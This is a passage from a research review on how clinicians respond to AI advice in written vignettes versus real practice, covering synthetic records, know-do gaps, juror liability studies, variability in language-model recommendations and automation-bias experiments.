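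Language models have a related weakness when they write patient records. Lin, Yu and Lee (2025), in *A Case Study Exploring the Current Landscape of Synthetic Medical Record Generation*, prompted a model from OpenAI's o1 family in four ways to write intensive-care records with 83 features each. From the simplest prompting to the most elaborate, the average mismatch on single features fell from 0.58 to 0.30 on their measure. They then trained a program on the generated records to predict which real patients would die. Over the same range of prompting, its score fell from 0.54 to 0.51, where guessing gives 0.50. The single values had improved, but the records contained almost nothing about how the values jointly relate to death.

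More recent models do better on averages. Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, gave three of them summary statistics for 1,000 real hip-fracture patients and asked each for 1,000 synthetic ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash reproduced the averages almost exactly, but one of its correlations was off by 0.26, and the worst in the Claude Sonnet 4.6 data was off by 0.71. In the GPT-5.6 Sol data, 44 synthetic patients had a partial hip replacement for a fracture below the neck of the thighbone, an unusual combination that no patient in the real sample had. The test was hard because the researchers supplied the averages but not the relationships between variables.

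Generators that learn from individual real records can keep much more detail. *High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort* reports that synthetic patients built this way worked as well as real ones for a prediction task. But checks of how the patients' illnesses developed over time found inconsistencies that the standard scores had missed.

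These studies judge whole populations, but a vignette researcher needs perhaps 25 cases, few enough for a clinician to read and correct. That review would catch an implausible hip operation, but not a set in which each patient is believable and the mix is wrong, such as one where nobody's blood pressure responds to treatment. The physicians who could not distinguish Park and colleagues' synthetic charts from real ones judged the charts one at a time, so their failure is weak evidence that the set as a whole resembled a hospital's patients.

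### Levels and contrasts

None of this makes vignettes useless, because researchers can ask two kinds of question with them. One is about a level, such as how many clinicians will choose the treatment that the AI recommends. The other is about a contrast: how many more will choose it because the AI recommended it. A paper test can get the level badly wrong and the contrast right. In this invented example, the figures are the percentage of clinicians who choose the treatment:

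| Setting | Without advice | With advice | Effect of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignette | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Ward, if the effect carries over | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Ward, if it does not | 30% | 33% | 3 points |

In the second row, the vignette overstated both levels by 20 points but still measured the effect of the advice correctly. In the third row, it got the effect wrong too. A researcher can't tell from the vignette data which row describes the ward. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because it only ensures that the advice caused the 20-point difference in the vignettes.

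To apply the contrast from written cases to the ward, the researcher has to assume that moving from paper to ward affects the decision equally with and without the advice. The assumption is plausible when the missing factor has nothing to do with the AI. A shortage of beds, for example, might make every doctor less willing to admit a patient, whatever the software recommends. The assumption is less plausible when the missing factor is bedside information. For the clinician with the 40% threshold, the advice reversed the decision on paper but did not change it at the bedside.

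Whether there is "no interaction" also depends on the scale. In the table, adding 20 points and multiplying the odds by about 2.3 both take the ward from 30% to 50%. If only 5% of doctors on the ward would choose the treatment unaided, adding 20 points would give 25%, but multiplying the odds by 2.3 would give about 11%. Researchers who want to transfer a result to a setting with a very different starting level have to choose a scale, and they cannot tell from the vignette data which is right.

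A hospital choosing between two ways of displaying the advice needs to assume only that whichever display works better in written cases also works better on the ward, though not necessarily by the same amount.

### Law, time and colleagues

Written cases leave out legal exposure, which probably interacts with AI advice. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and colleagues asked more than 1,300 lay people to act as jurors in invented malpractice cases (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). In one case, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. Jurors sided with the patient a little over 56% of the time when nobody mentioned AI, half the time when an AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% of the time when the AI had found it (Bettelheim, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, 2026). In the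 other case, a radiologist had missed a lung cancer that the AI had flagged, and the figure was 78.7%.

Telling jurors how often the AI made mistakes made them more lenient. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* summarizes a follow-up with 282 mock jurors. Nearly 75% faulted a radiologist who looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, but only 53% did when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. Vignette researchers often have participants answer before and after seeing the AI's advice to measure whether they change their minds, so participants work in the legally safer way whether or not their hospitals do.

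These jurors were also reading about invented people, so the difference between 50% and 72.9% is more believable than either figure is as a forecast of real verdicts, particularly since most malpractice cases settle out of court.

Legal risk also pushes radiologists mainly toward acting on an AI's warning. A radiologist who ignores a warning and is wrong may face a harsher jury, while one who orders a further scan faces little risk. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast-imaging specialists named fear of lawsuits as a source of stress. Someone filling in a questionnaire cannot be sued over the answer, so a vignette may understate how often radiologists act on an AI's warning. It does not necessarily understate how often they accept an AI's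 reassurance, and the jury studies did not test conflicts with that kind of advice.

Written cases also leave out time pressure and responsibility for a real patient, and the effects of these omissions are harder to predict. A busy doctor might accept the AI's advice, or ignore it, to avoid spending time checking a disagreement. A participant at home might think for longer than a doctor on a ward could, or rush because no patient is affected by the answer. Responsibility for a real patient could make a doctor more careful about both accepting and rejecting the advice.

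Many vignettes also force a choice that doctors could postpone in practice. On a ward, a doctor who disagrees with the software can ask a colleague, repeat a blood test or wait until morning. A study that offers only "treat" and "don't treat" will record some of these doctors as following the software's advice and others as overriding it, although most would not yet have done either on a ward.

Repeated use of a tool changes how a doctor responds when it disagrees with them. After a few hundred patients, a doctor has some idea of when the tool tends to be wrong, and may have stopped reading its output. Participants in a vignette study usually use an unfamiliar tool for an hour and never learn how the patients fared, so their answers show, at best, how doctors respond on the first day of use.

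### One frozen answer

A vignette also fixes the AI's advice in advance. This is not a problem for a conventional risk score, which always gives the same number for the same patient data, but a language model can give a different answer each time.

In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) gave six models four short hospital cases, five times each. One case was a man with heart failure whose hemoglobin had dropped to 6.9, just under the usual transfusion threshold of 7. Four models recommended transfusion in most of their runs and two recommended waiting. The models split three to three on whether to restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer, and again on whether to send home a man with a slightly worse kidney test. In 12 of the 24 model-case pairs, the recommendation changed at least once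 across the five runs, and in six of those pairs the runs split three to two.

Landon and colleagues chose cases on which doctors disagree, described them in a few lines, and tested models from spring 2025, so current tools with access to the full record may give more consistent answers. *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models*, a study of treatment decisions for real patients, found that GPT-4 and PaLM 2 gave the same recommendation in ten runs on the same data. The results may differ because published guidelines cover that study's treatment decisions more fully than Landon's borderline cases. But five identical answers are weak evidence of consistency, since a model that gives a particular recommendation 80% of the time will give it five times in a row about one time in three.

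A researcher who pastes one of these answers into a vignette shows every participant the same advice. On a ward, two doctors could ask the same model about the same patient, and only one might get advice that conflicts with their own judgment. If the model recommends transfusion in three runs out of five, a study that shows only "transfuse" leaves out the advice doctors would get the other two-fifths of the time. Researchers can apply Brunswik's rule about sampling situations to the advice by running the model many times and assigning participants to different answers in proportion to how often they occur. Landon and colleagues suggest that clinicians ask again or consult a second model, and those who do will sometimes get opposing recommendations.

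## Studies of the same clinicians on paper and in practice

Researchers can check whether written cases leave out too much by giving clinicians a case and then finding out what the same clinicians do when such a patient arrives. Several groups have made this comparison since the late 1990s, nearly always without AI. In some studies the clinicians' written answers were close to what they did in practice, and in others the two differed by 60 percentage points or more.

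### Written cases and unannounced actors

Much of the case for vignettes rests on *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000), by the physician John Peabody and colleagues. In 1997 they sent actors, unannounced, to 20 doctors at two US veterans' medical centers. The actors presented eight cases of four common conditions and reported what each doctor had done. The doctors also answered vignettes that matched the actors' stories exactly, and the researchers collected the doctors' notes on the actors' visits. They marked all three sources against the same checklist, drawn from national guidelines and local expert panels. A doctor's score was the percentage of the listed steps that the doctor had taken.

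The average score was 76.2% from the actors' reports, 71.0% from the vignettes and 65.6% from the notes. If the actors' reports are correct, the vignettes were a better guide to practice than the medical record, probably because doctors do things they don't write down. This pattern held for each condition, at both hospitals and at every level of training, but it was weaker when the researchers looked separately at history-taking, examination, diagnosis and treatment. Doctors who had already seen an actor with the same illness did not seem to answer its vignette differently. UCSF (2004), the university where Peabody taught, described a follow-up study that judged computerized vignettes accurate and inexpensive.

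These scores show that the doctors as a group did about as much on paper as in the clinic, but not that each doctor did the same things in both. Suppose a doctor takes seven of the checklist's ten steps on paper and seven with the actor. The doctor scores 70% both times, but if only four steps appear in both sets, the doctor behaved differently on the other six. Equal averages are therefore not enough for a study of AI advice, where the question is whether a particular doctor's plan for a particular patient differs from the software's.

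Something like this happened in a small study in Myanmar. Aung, Montagu and colleagues (2012), in *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality*, watched 20 private practitioners examine a real child with a fever. One to five days later they returned with an actor playing the mother and a life-size doll playing the child. The practitioners knew that the second visit was a test, and the same senior educator observed both. These are some of the average scores:

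| What the observer scored | Real child | Actor and doll | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking for breathing trouble | 0.75 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Checking for dark urine, a sign of severe malaria | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Asking about malaria drugs already taken | 1.55 | 0.3 | 5 |
| Doing and reading a rapid malaria test | 30 | 29 | 30 |
| Whole examination | 46.8 | 45.5 | 61 |

The totals differ by only 1.3 points, although the practitioners checked different things. Almost half the points came from the rapid test, which nearly everyone performed and read correctly, so the totals could hardly have differed much.

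### Obstetricians and their own past cases

Researchers can also compare decisions one by one. *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes* (Rousseau, Rozenberg and Ravaud, 2015) did this for severe bleeding after childbirth, which doctors treat in stages, starting with drugs and removing the womb only if nothing else works. The researchers built 66 vignettes from patient files at seven maternity units in the Paris area, changed the identifying details and divided each case into steps. Thirty senior obstetricians each answered four vignettes online. Two came from cases the obstetrician had managed a year or more earlier and two from colleagues' cases, but nobody told the obstetricians this. At each step they chose treatments from a list and could not go back.

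The final treatment on paper matched the real one in 49 of 60 answers (82%) about the obstetricians' own cases, and in 29 of 60 (48%) about their colleagues' cases. With only five possible final treatments, some answers would match by luck. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two sets of decisions would match if one set were shuffled at random. Among the obstetricians' own cases, 12 of 60 ended in a hysterectomy in practice and 12 of 60 on paper, so a shuffled pair would agree on hysterectomy 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Adding the same figure for each of the other four treatments gives 25.4%. Kappa is then (0.817 − 0.254) / (1 − 0.254) = 0.75. For the colleagues' cases, chance agreement is 26.5% and kappa is 0.30.

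A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.75 is "substantial" and 0.30 is "fair." With 60 answers in each group the estimates are rough, but their 95% confidence intervals (0.62 to 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.48) don't overlap. Correcting for chance can matter a lot. In Myanmar, the practitioners' history-taking scores for the real child and the doll agreed 91.9% of the time, but chance alone would have produced 92.8% agreement, so kappa was −0.12.

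The obstetricians' answers about their colleagues' cases are a clear example of totals hiding disagreement:

| Final treatment | Cases in reality | Cases on paper | Same in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug to contract the womb | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pressure from inside the womb (tamponade) | 15 | 13 | 5 |
| Blocking the arteries (embolization) | 22 | 23 | 10 |
| Other surgery | 11 | 12 | 5 |
| Hysterectomy | 11 | 11 | 8 |
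| Total | 60 | 60 | 29 |

More than half of the individual decisions on paper differed from those in practice, as one would expect when different doctors make them. Comparing only the number of cases would have hidden this, because the totals were almost the same.

The obstetricians' answers were much closer to what they had done themselves in practice than to what a colleague had done. This is encouraging for research on conflicting advice, which treats a clinician's first answer as that clinician's own judgment. The obstetricians might have remembered their own cases, so Rousseau and colleagues asked them to pick the two cases most like ones they had managed. Only one of the 30 picked exactly the right two. Guessing would succeed one time in six, or about five times in 30, so there is no sign that they recognized their cases.

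A subtler problem is that the vignettes came from the files. A doctor who acted on a finding probably wrote it down, so it appeared in the vignette and could prompt the same decision again. A finding the doctor overlooked would be missing from both the file and the vignette.

The obstetricians' written answers matched the final treatment better than the order of treatments. When obstetricians answered about their own cases, two specialists judged the sequence on paper to be close to the real one in 43 of 60 answers (72%). In five of the other 17, the obstetrician had performed a hysterectomy immediately in the real case but tried something else first on paper. In another five, the obstetrician chose tamponade on paper but had not used it in the real case. Tamponade had since become common in France, so some of these doctors had probably changed their practice.

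Rousseau and colleagues give two possible reasons for the delayed hysterectomies. A written case cannot reproduce the urgency of a woman bleeding heavily, and the obstetricians may have wanted to look good, since guidelines treat hysterectomy as a last resort. The study can't separate these explanations, but the delay matters for research on AI advice either way. If a tool had advised trying embolization first in those five cases, it would have contradicted what the doctors did in the delivery room but broadly agreed with what they said on paper, so a vignette study would have recorded little or no conflict.

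### What practitioners in India know and do

The know-do gap is the difference between what clinicians say is right for a case and what they do when such a patient comes. Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues (2015), in *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care*, measured it among 340 practitioners in rural Bihar, one of India's poorest states. Four out of five had no medical degree. In an interview, one researcher used a script to answer the practitioner's questions about a two-year-old boy with diarrhea, while another noted the questions and the practitioner's recommendations. Within two months, an actor playing the father of such a child, who was supposedly at home, visited 178 of the practitioners unannounced. The other 162 had a visit about a child with pneumonia.

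The right treatment for the diarrhea was oral rehydration salts, a cheap powder that people mix with water to prevent dehydration. In the interviews 72.4% of practitioners recommended them, but only 17.4% offered them to the actor. This table shows everything they recommended or gave for diarrhea:

| Treatment for diarrhea | In the interview | With the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Rehydration salts, no unnecessary drugs | 3.5% | 0% |
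| Rehydration salts plus unnecessary drugs | 68.8% | 17.4% |
| Antibiotics or other harmful drugs, no rehydration salts | 20.9% | 71.9% |
| Other treatment, no harmful drugs | 6.2% | 3.4% |
| No treatment | 0.6% | 7.3% |

Mohanan and colleagues emphasize that harmful treatment rose from 20.9% in the interviews to 71.9% with the actors. These figures leave out practitioners who gave unnecessary drugs along with the salts, and including them brings the shares to 89.7% and 89.3%. The interviews therefore predicted the use of unnecessary drugs almost exactly, and overstated only how often practitioners would add the salts. A researcher could use the same data to argue for or against vignettes, depending on whether the study was about the unnecessary drugs or the salts.

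For pneumonia the gap was smaller. In the interviews, 11.8% of practitioners recommended treatment without antibiotics, which is wrong for this illness, and 14.8% did so with the actor. But 21.0% gave the actor no treatment, compared with 4.7% in the interviews. About a third asked the father to bring the child in, which they couldn't ask of an interviewer who had described the whole case.

The interviews also prompted practitioners to give a diagnosis more often than they usually would. In the interview, 99.1% named a diagnosis for the diarrhea, but only 6.2% did so with the actor, in visits that averaged 1.6 minutes.

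Researchers have found even larger gaps for tuberculosis. According to *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients*, researchers in China and Delhi sent actors posing as patients to health workers and returned some weeks later with a vignette of the same case. The share of health workers who ordered a chest X-ray or a sputum test was higher for the vignette than for the actor, by 47 percentage points in China and 62 in Delhi. The way the vignettes were presented may explain some of this gap. In *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, interviewers told the health workers that the patient would comply with any instructions, whereas a real patient may refuse to pay for an X-ray or travel to get one.

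### Why providers prescribe antibiotics they know are wrong

The studies in Bihar and China measured the gap without establishing its cause. In *Investigating the know-do gap in antibiotics prescribing*, Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by varying what the actors said and how the providers earned their money. They studied 2,282 private providers in Bihar and Karnataka, including doctors, rural practitioners and pharmacists. Providers answered a vignette about a child with viral diarrhea, which antibiotics do not treat, and an actor described the same case to them in person, according to *Study highlights gaps between antibiotic knowledge, appropriate prescribing*, a news brief from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research center.

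Half of the providers said on paper that they would prescribe antibiotics, and 70% prescribed them to the actor. Of those who had correctly said on paper that they would not, 62% did. The published figures imply that about three-quarters of those who had said they would also did, so knowing a provider's answer on paper would only slightly improve a prediction of what that provider would do.

In randomized experiments, some actors said they would prefer rehydration salts. Duke University, where some of the researchers work, reports that stating this preference reduced antibiotic prescribing by 17 percentage points. Removing the providers' profit from selling antibiotics or giving them a supply of the salts had no meaningful effect. Wagner and colleagues conclude that providers prescribe antibiotics because they believe patients want them. They also asked 1,189 caregivers to choose between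 providers, and the caregivers did not prefer those who gave antibiotics. Because that choice was also hypothetical, it is weaker evidence of what parents want than the actors' visits are of what providers do.

Wagner and colleagues estimate that prescribing would fall by 6 percentage points if every provider knew the right answer, and by 30 points if everyone who knew it acted on it. If an AI tool convinced every provider that the child doesn't need antibiotics, prescribing in a vignette study could fall from 50% to zero. In the clinic, it would fall by about 6 points, from 70% to 64%, if the advice worked only by giving providers knowledge. The actual effect might be larger, because a provider could show the parent the screen to justify not prescribing, but a vignette without a parent in it would not measure that.

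### Mammograms read twice

Paper and practice should probably differ least for radiologists, since they work mostly from images, which a researcher can show them again. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), by Gur and colleagues, nine experienced radiologists read mammograms that they had already read in the clinic, along with others they had not seen. The researchers compared the answers with the original clinical decisions about whether to call women back for more tests. On average, the radiologists were more accurate in the clinic than in the laboratory, and their accuracy in the clinic varied less from one radiologist to another. Gur and colleagues conclude that laboratory experiments may not represent either accuracy or variation well.

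Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, suggest that software could explain some of this. The radiologists had computer-aided detection, an older kind of program that marks suspicious areas on an image, in the clinic but not in the laboratory. If that affected their results, the study partly measured the effect of a decision-support tool.

Soh and colleagues tried to keep conditions the same. They asked each of ten expert readers in an Australian screening program to reassess up to 200 mammograms that the reader had assessed in the previous five years. Five readers did this twice, once in their usual clinic and once in a laboratory, with the women's earlier mammograms available as in normal work. The other five read in the laboratory without the earlier images.

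The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which shows how similarly two sets of ratings rank the same cases. Agreement between the original reports and the repeat readings was 0.72 in the clinic and 0.73 in the laboratory, so the setting made almost no difference. It was 0.69 without the earlier images, though different people did those readings.

These values can make the agreement look stronger than it is. With only two sets of ratings, W = (1 + r) / 2, where r is the rank correlation, so unrelated ratings give a W of 0.5. The values from 0.69 to 0.73 correspond to correlations of roughly 0.38 to 0.46.

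The correlation of 0.46 is not far below the one found when radiologists read the same images twice. Soh and colleagues had five other experts read one of the sets twice in the same laboratory, and W was 0.77, a correlation of about 0.54. Most of the disagreement between practice and the test was therefore the ordinary inconsistency of people looking at difficult images. Practice and the test matched better for the group than for individuals. In six of the 15 comparisons, agreement fell into the lower of the researchers' two middle categories.

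Unlike the radiologists in the 2008 study, these readers did somewhat better in the test than in the clinic, mainly because they seemed to find more cancers. This is probably due in part to how Soh and colleagues chose the images. A complete set contained ten cancers that the reader had found in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, which fixed the reader's clinical detection rate at 50%. Readers normally find more than half of the cancers they see, and on a second look they would catch some of those they had missed by chance. The five experts who read a set built from someone else's mistakes found 70% both times.

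### Why the studies disagree

Researchers can't correct vignette results by a fixed amount, because vignettes understate clinicians' performance in some studies and overstate it in others. Doctors at the veterans' hospitals did slightly more in the clinic than on paper, while practitioners in India did much less. One group of radiologists was more accurate in the clinic, and another seemed more accurate in the test.

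How closely written cases match practice depends partly on what researchers count. Peabody and colleagues scored long lists of steps, so a question a doctor forgot on paper could offset one the doctor skipped in the clinic. The Indian researchers counted single treatments, where one practitioner's errors can't cancel out. If Mohanan and colleagues had counted only how many practitioners gave unnecessary drugs, they would also have reported a close match.

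Rousseau and colleagues and Soh and colleagues gave clinicians their own past cases and found answers fairly close to practice. Gur and colleagues also used radiologists' own mammograms but found worse performance in the laboratory, so using a clinician's own cases doesn't guarantee a match. The type of case may also have helped where the match was close, because patients have little room to ask for a particular treatment when a radiologist is reading a mammogram or a woman has a life-threatening hemorrhage. In the Indian clinics, providers based a large part of the decision on what they thought the parents wanted. No study has separated the effect of using clinicians' own cases from the effect of case type, for example by building vignettes from a family doctor's own records of patients who asked for antibiotics.

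The evidence that patient demand widens the gap between paper and practice is strong, because Wagner and colleagues randomly varied what the actors asked for. The evidence for urgency consists of five delayed hysterectomies, which could have another explanation. The evidence for financial incentives is weak. The profit experiment found no effect, and Mohanan and colleagues' finding that practitioners in public clinics asked the actors fewer questions rests on about seven people.

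Training probably matters too. Wagner and colleagues found the largest gaps among rural practitioners and pharmacy staff, who had the least training, but CIDRAP reports large gaps among all types of provider, including doctors.

Most of these studies also lack a repeat-reading baseline like the one Soh and colleagues used. Rousseau and colleagues found that 82% of final treatments matched, but they did not ask the obstetricians to answer the same vignette twice. If the same doctor would repeat an answer 85% of the time, 82% is nearly as good as any method could do, but if the figure is 98%, the doctors' own inconsistency can't explain most of the gap between paper and practice.

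### Comparisons that include AI advice

None of these studies tested how clinicians respond to AI advice. No study seems to have given the same clinicians the same conflicting advice both in a vignette and with a real patient. Two studies from 2026 come close, each in a different way.

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, linked doctors' answers about written cases to records of their real practice. They gave 372 Danish family doctors cases of possible urinary tract infection. The doctors estimated the chance of infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics, then saw a test result and answered again. The result came from either a familiar urine dipstick test or a hypothetical AI tool with the same accuracy. Doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick, and about a third ignored the AI.

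The researchers then used Danish administrative data to compare the clinics of doctors who had ignored the AI with those of doctors who had used it. The two groups were similar in prescribing and quality of care, but the clinics of doctors who had ignored the AI used less technology in general. This is some indirect evidence that a doctor's reaction to AI on paper reflects something about real practice. The records describe clinics rather than individual doctors, and the tool didn't exist, so nobody could check whether the same doctors would ignore it with their own patients.

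Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied visits by real patients to two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers, who have three years of training, examined each patient and wrote a plan for tests and treatment. A large language model then commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. For ethical reasons, the plans had no effect on care. A physician independently examined and treated the same patient, then rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. A panel of academic physicians also rated some of the plans from the written notes alone.

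The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the AI's comments. The academic physicians, who had only the notes, preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement. The physicians who saw the patients could be wrong too, but laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia did not clearly support the academics' view either. After the AI's comments, the health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more urinary tract infection and anemia tests that would have. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

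Missing bedside information was only part of the cause. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms that the on-site physician had recorded, its comments improved, but they closed only a small fraction of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physician's. The health workers also didn't filter the advice well. They followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

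In many vignette studies, the experts who decide which answers are correct have only the written case to go on, like the academic physicians in Kano. If AI advice makes a plan read better without making it better for the patient, such a study would count a clinician who follows the advice as having improved and one who rejects it as relying too little on the tool.

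## Randomized vignette experiments with wrong or discordant AI advice

To find out how AI advice changes decisions, researchers usually give many clinicians the same written cases and randomly assign the advice each one sees. For the same case, one doctor sees a correct AI diagnosis, another sees a wrong one, and in some experiments a third sees no advice. The researchers then score every answer against a reference standard and compare the groups.

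Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in skill, experience and attitude to AI, so if the doctors who saw the wrong diagnosis do worse, the advice is almost certainly the reason. The heart-pump study had no such comparison, so it could not distinguish between the possible causes of the silences. Random assignment doesn't ensure that the reference standard is correct, though.

Researchers also have to separate the effect of wrong advice from the difficulty of the case. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians using an AI tool reached the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the tool was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. The researchers interpret this gap as automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. But if the tool's errors fell mostly on hard cases, clinicians would have done worse on those cases even without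 advice. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, a 2021 experiment with 22 physicians, half read 16 cases with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, and half read the same cases without it. The list lacked the correct diagnosis in eight cases, and the unaided group's answers show how hard those eight were.

The choice of comparison group affects the size of the result. Suppose doctors diagnose 75% of cases correctly on their own, 85% with correct advice and 45% with wrong advice (all invented figures). Comparing wrong advice with correct advice gives a gap of 40 points, but only 30 of those points are harm from the wrong advice. The other 10 are the benefit of correct advice. Several of the experiments below had no group without advice, so their gaps combine the harm and the benefit.

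### Experiments from 2021 to 2023

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a short vignette and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI system and others it came from an experienced radiologist. Each participant got wrong advice on two randomly chosen cases and correct advice on the other six.

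Both groups of physicians were much more accurate when the advice was correct. The radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when it was labeled as coming from AI, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses. Their ratings alone would have wrongly suggested that they followed AI-labeled advice less.

Gaube and colleagues also reported how individual physicians did on the two cases with wrong advice. Among the internal and emergency physicians, 41.7% got both cases wrong and 17.3% got both right. Among radiologists, 27.5% got both wrong and 28.3% got both right. Two cases per person are too few to show that some physicians are gullible and others critical. The published shares imply that the internal and emergency physicians misdiagnosed about 62% of the wrong-advice cases. If each of them had the same 62% chance of error on each case, about 39% would get both wrong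 and 14% both right, which is close to the reported figures. The radiologists' figures are similarly close to what equal susceptibility would produce.

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard (2023) asked clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused a patient's respiratory failure. Each clinician saw six AI predictions, three of them systematically biased, and the researchers randomized whether the predictions came with explanations. At baseline, without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time. The unbiased predictions improved their accuracy, with or without explanations, but the biased ones reduced it by more.

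Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, studied prescribing in intensive care rather than diagnosis. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, cite it among studies that measured whether clinicians accepted advice but not how good the advice was. In their own sepsis experiment, they tried to measure both.

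### Errors planted in a language model's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a trial from Pakistan, published in NEJM AI in April 2026. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that covered how language models work and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six vignettes.

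Three physicians scored the participants' reasoning without knowing which group it came from. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. The participants' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set. These averages cover all six cases, but both groups got the same advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap in correct diagnoses on the other three would have been about 29 points.

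Planted errors still affected these physicians after 20 hours of training. The trial doesn't show whether the training helped, because everyone had received it. It also had no group without AI, so part of the gap may have arisen because correct recommendations helped the control group.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) then tested a way to reduce the problem. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic light derived from the judgments of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

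The planted errors probably made the traffic light look better than it would in practice. Other models have a good chance of detecting an error that a researcher inserted. But when a language model makes its own mistake, perhaps because the case resembles a more common disease, other models may make the same mistake and give it a green light.

### Patient outcomes that contradict the AI

Participants in these experiments had to notice an error from the case itself. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) let physicians see the results of their decisions. Physicians recruited online treated 60 fictitious patients with the made-up Lyndsay syndrome, one after another. An AI had labeled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had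 recovered.

The labels gave no useful information, since the drug worked equally well in both groups. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group. Vinas and colleagues treat the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug as the correct rating.

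| | Experiment 1, "high" | Experiment 1, "low" | Experiment 2, "high" | Experiment 2, "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug | 89.3% | 55.7% | 78.3% | 36.8% |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Physicians treated the "high" patients far more often and rated the drug as more effective for them. Physicians' attitudes to AI, measured in the first experiment, made no clear difference to how often they gave the drug. Vinas and colleagues conclude that physicians, like members of the public tested earlier, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI.

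An individual physician saw less contradictory evidence than this suggests. In the first experiment, the average physician gave the drug to about 27 "high" patients and 17 "low" ones. In groups that small, recovery rates can easily differ by 15 points by chance, and differences of up to 28 points are not unusual. A physician who initially believed the label and ended up rating the drug 18.5 points more effective in the "high" group had seen little evidence that ruled out such a difference.

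The belief in a useless drug is harder to excuse. In the second experiment, the average physician could compare about 35 treated patients with 25 untreated ones, who recovered at the same rate, and still rated the drug well above zero. Some physicians may have misread the question and reported the share of treated patients who recovered, without subtracting those who would have recovered anyway. That share was 70%, and the average rating for "high" patients was close to 70 in both experiments. Physicians who misread the question this way would give about the same answer for both drugs.

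Vinas and colleagues say the task may be too artificial to support strong conclusions about practice. They did not tell participants whether anyone had validated the AI, and suspect that most assumed someone had. The physicians also had no symptoms, test results or experience of the disease to weigh against the label. On a ward, a doctor usually disagrees with an AI because of that kind of knowledge. These experiments tested whether recoveries alone would change a physician's mind.

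### Sepsis advice that was often wrong

The experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues is the most informative of those from 2026, because the advice came from a working model and the clinicians' options were not limited to one right and one wrong answer. It concerned treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Doctors treat the low pressure with fluids, vasopressors or both, and often disagree about the amounts.

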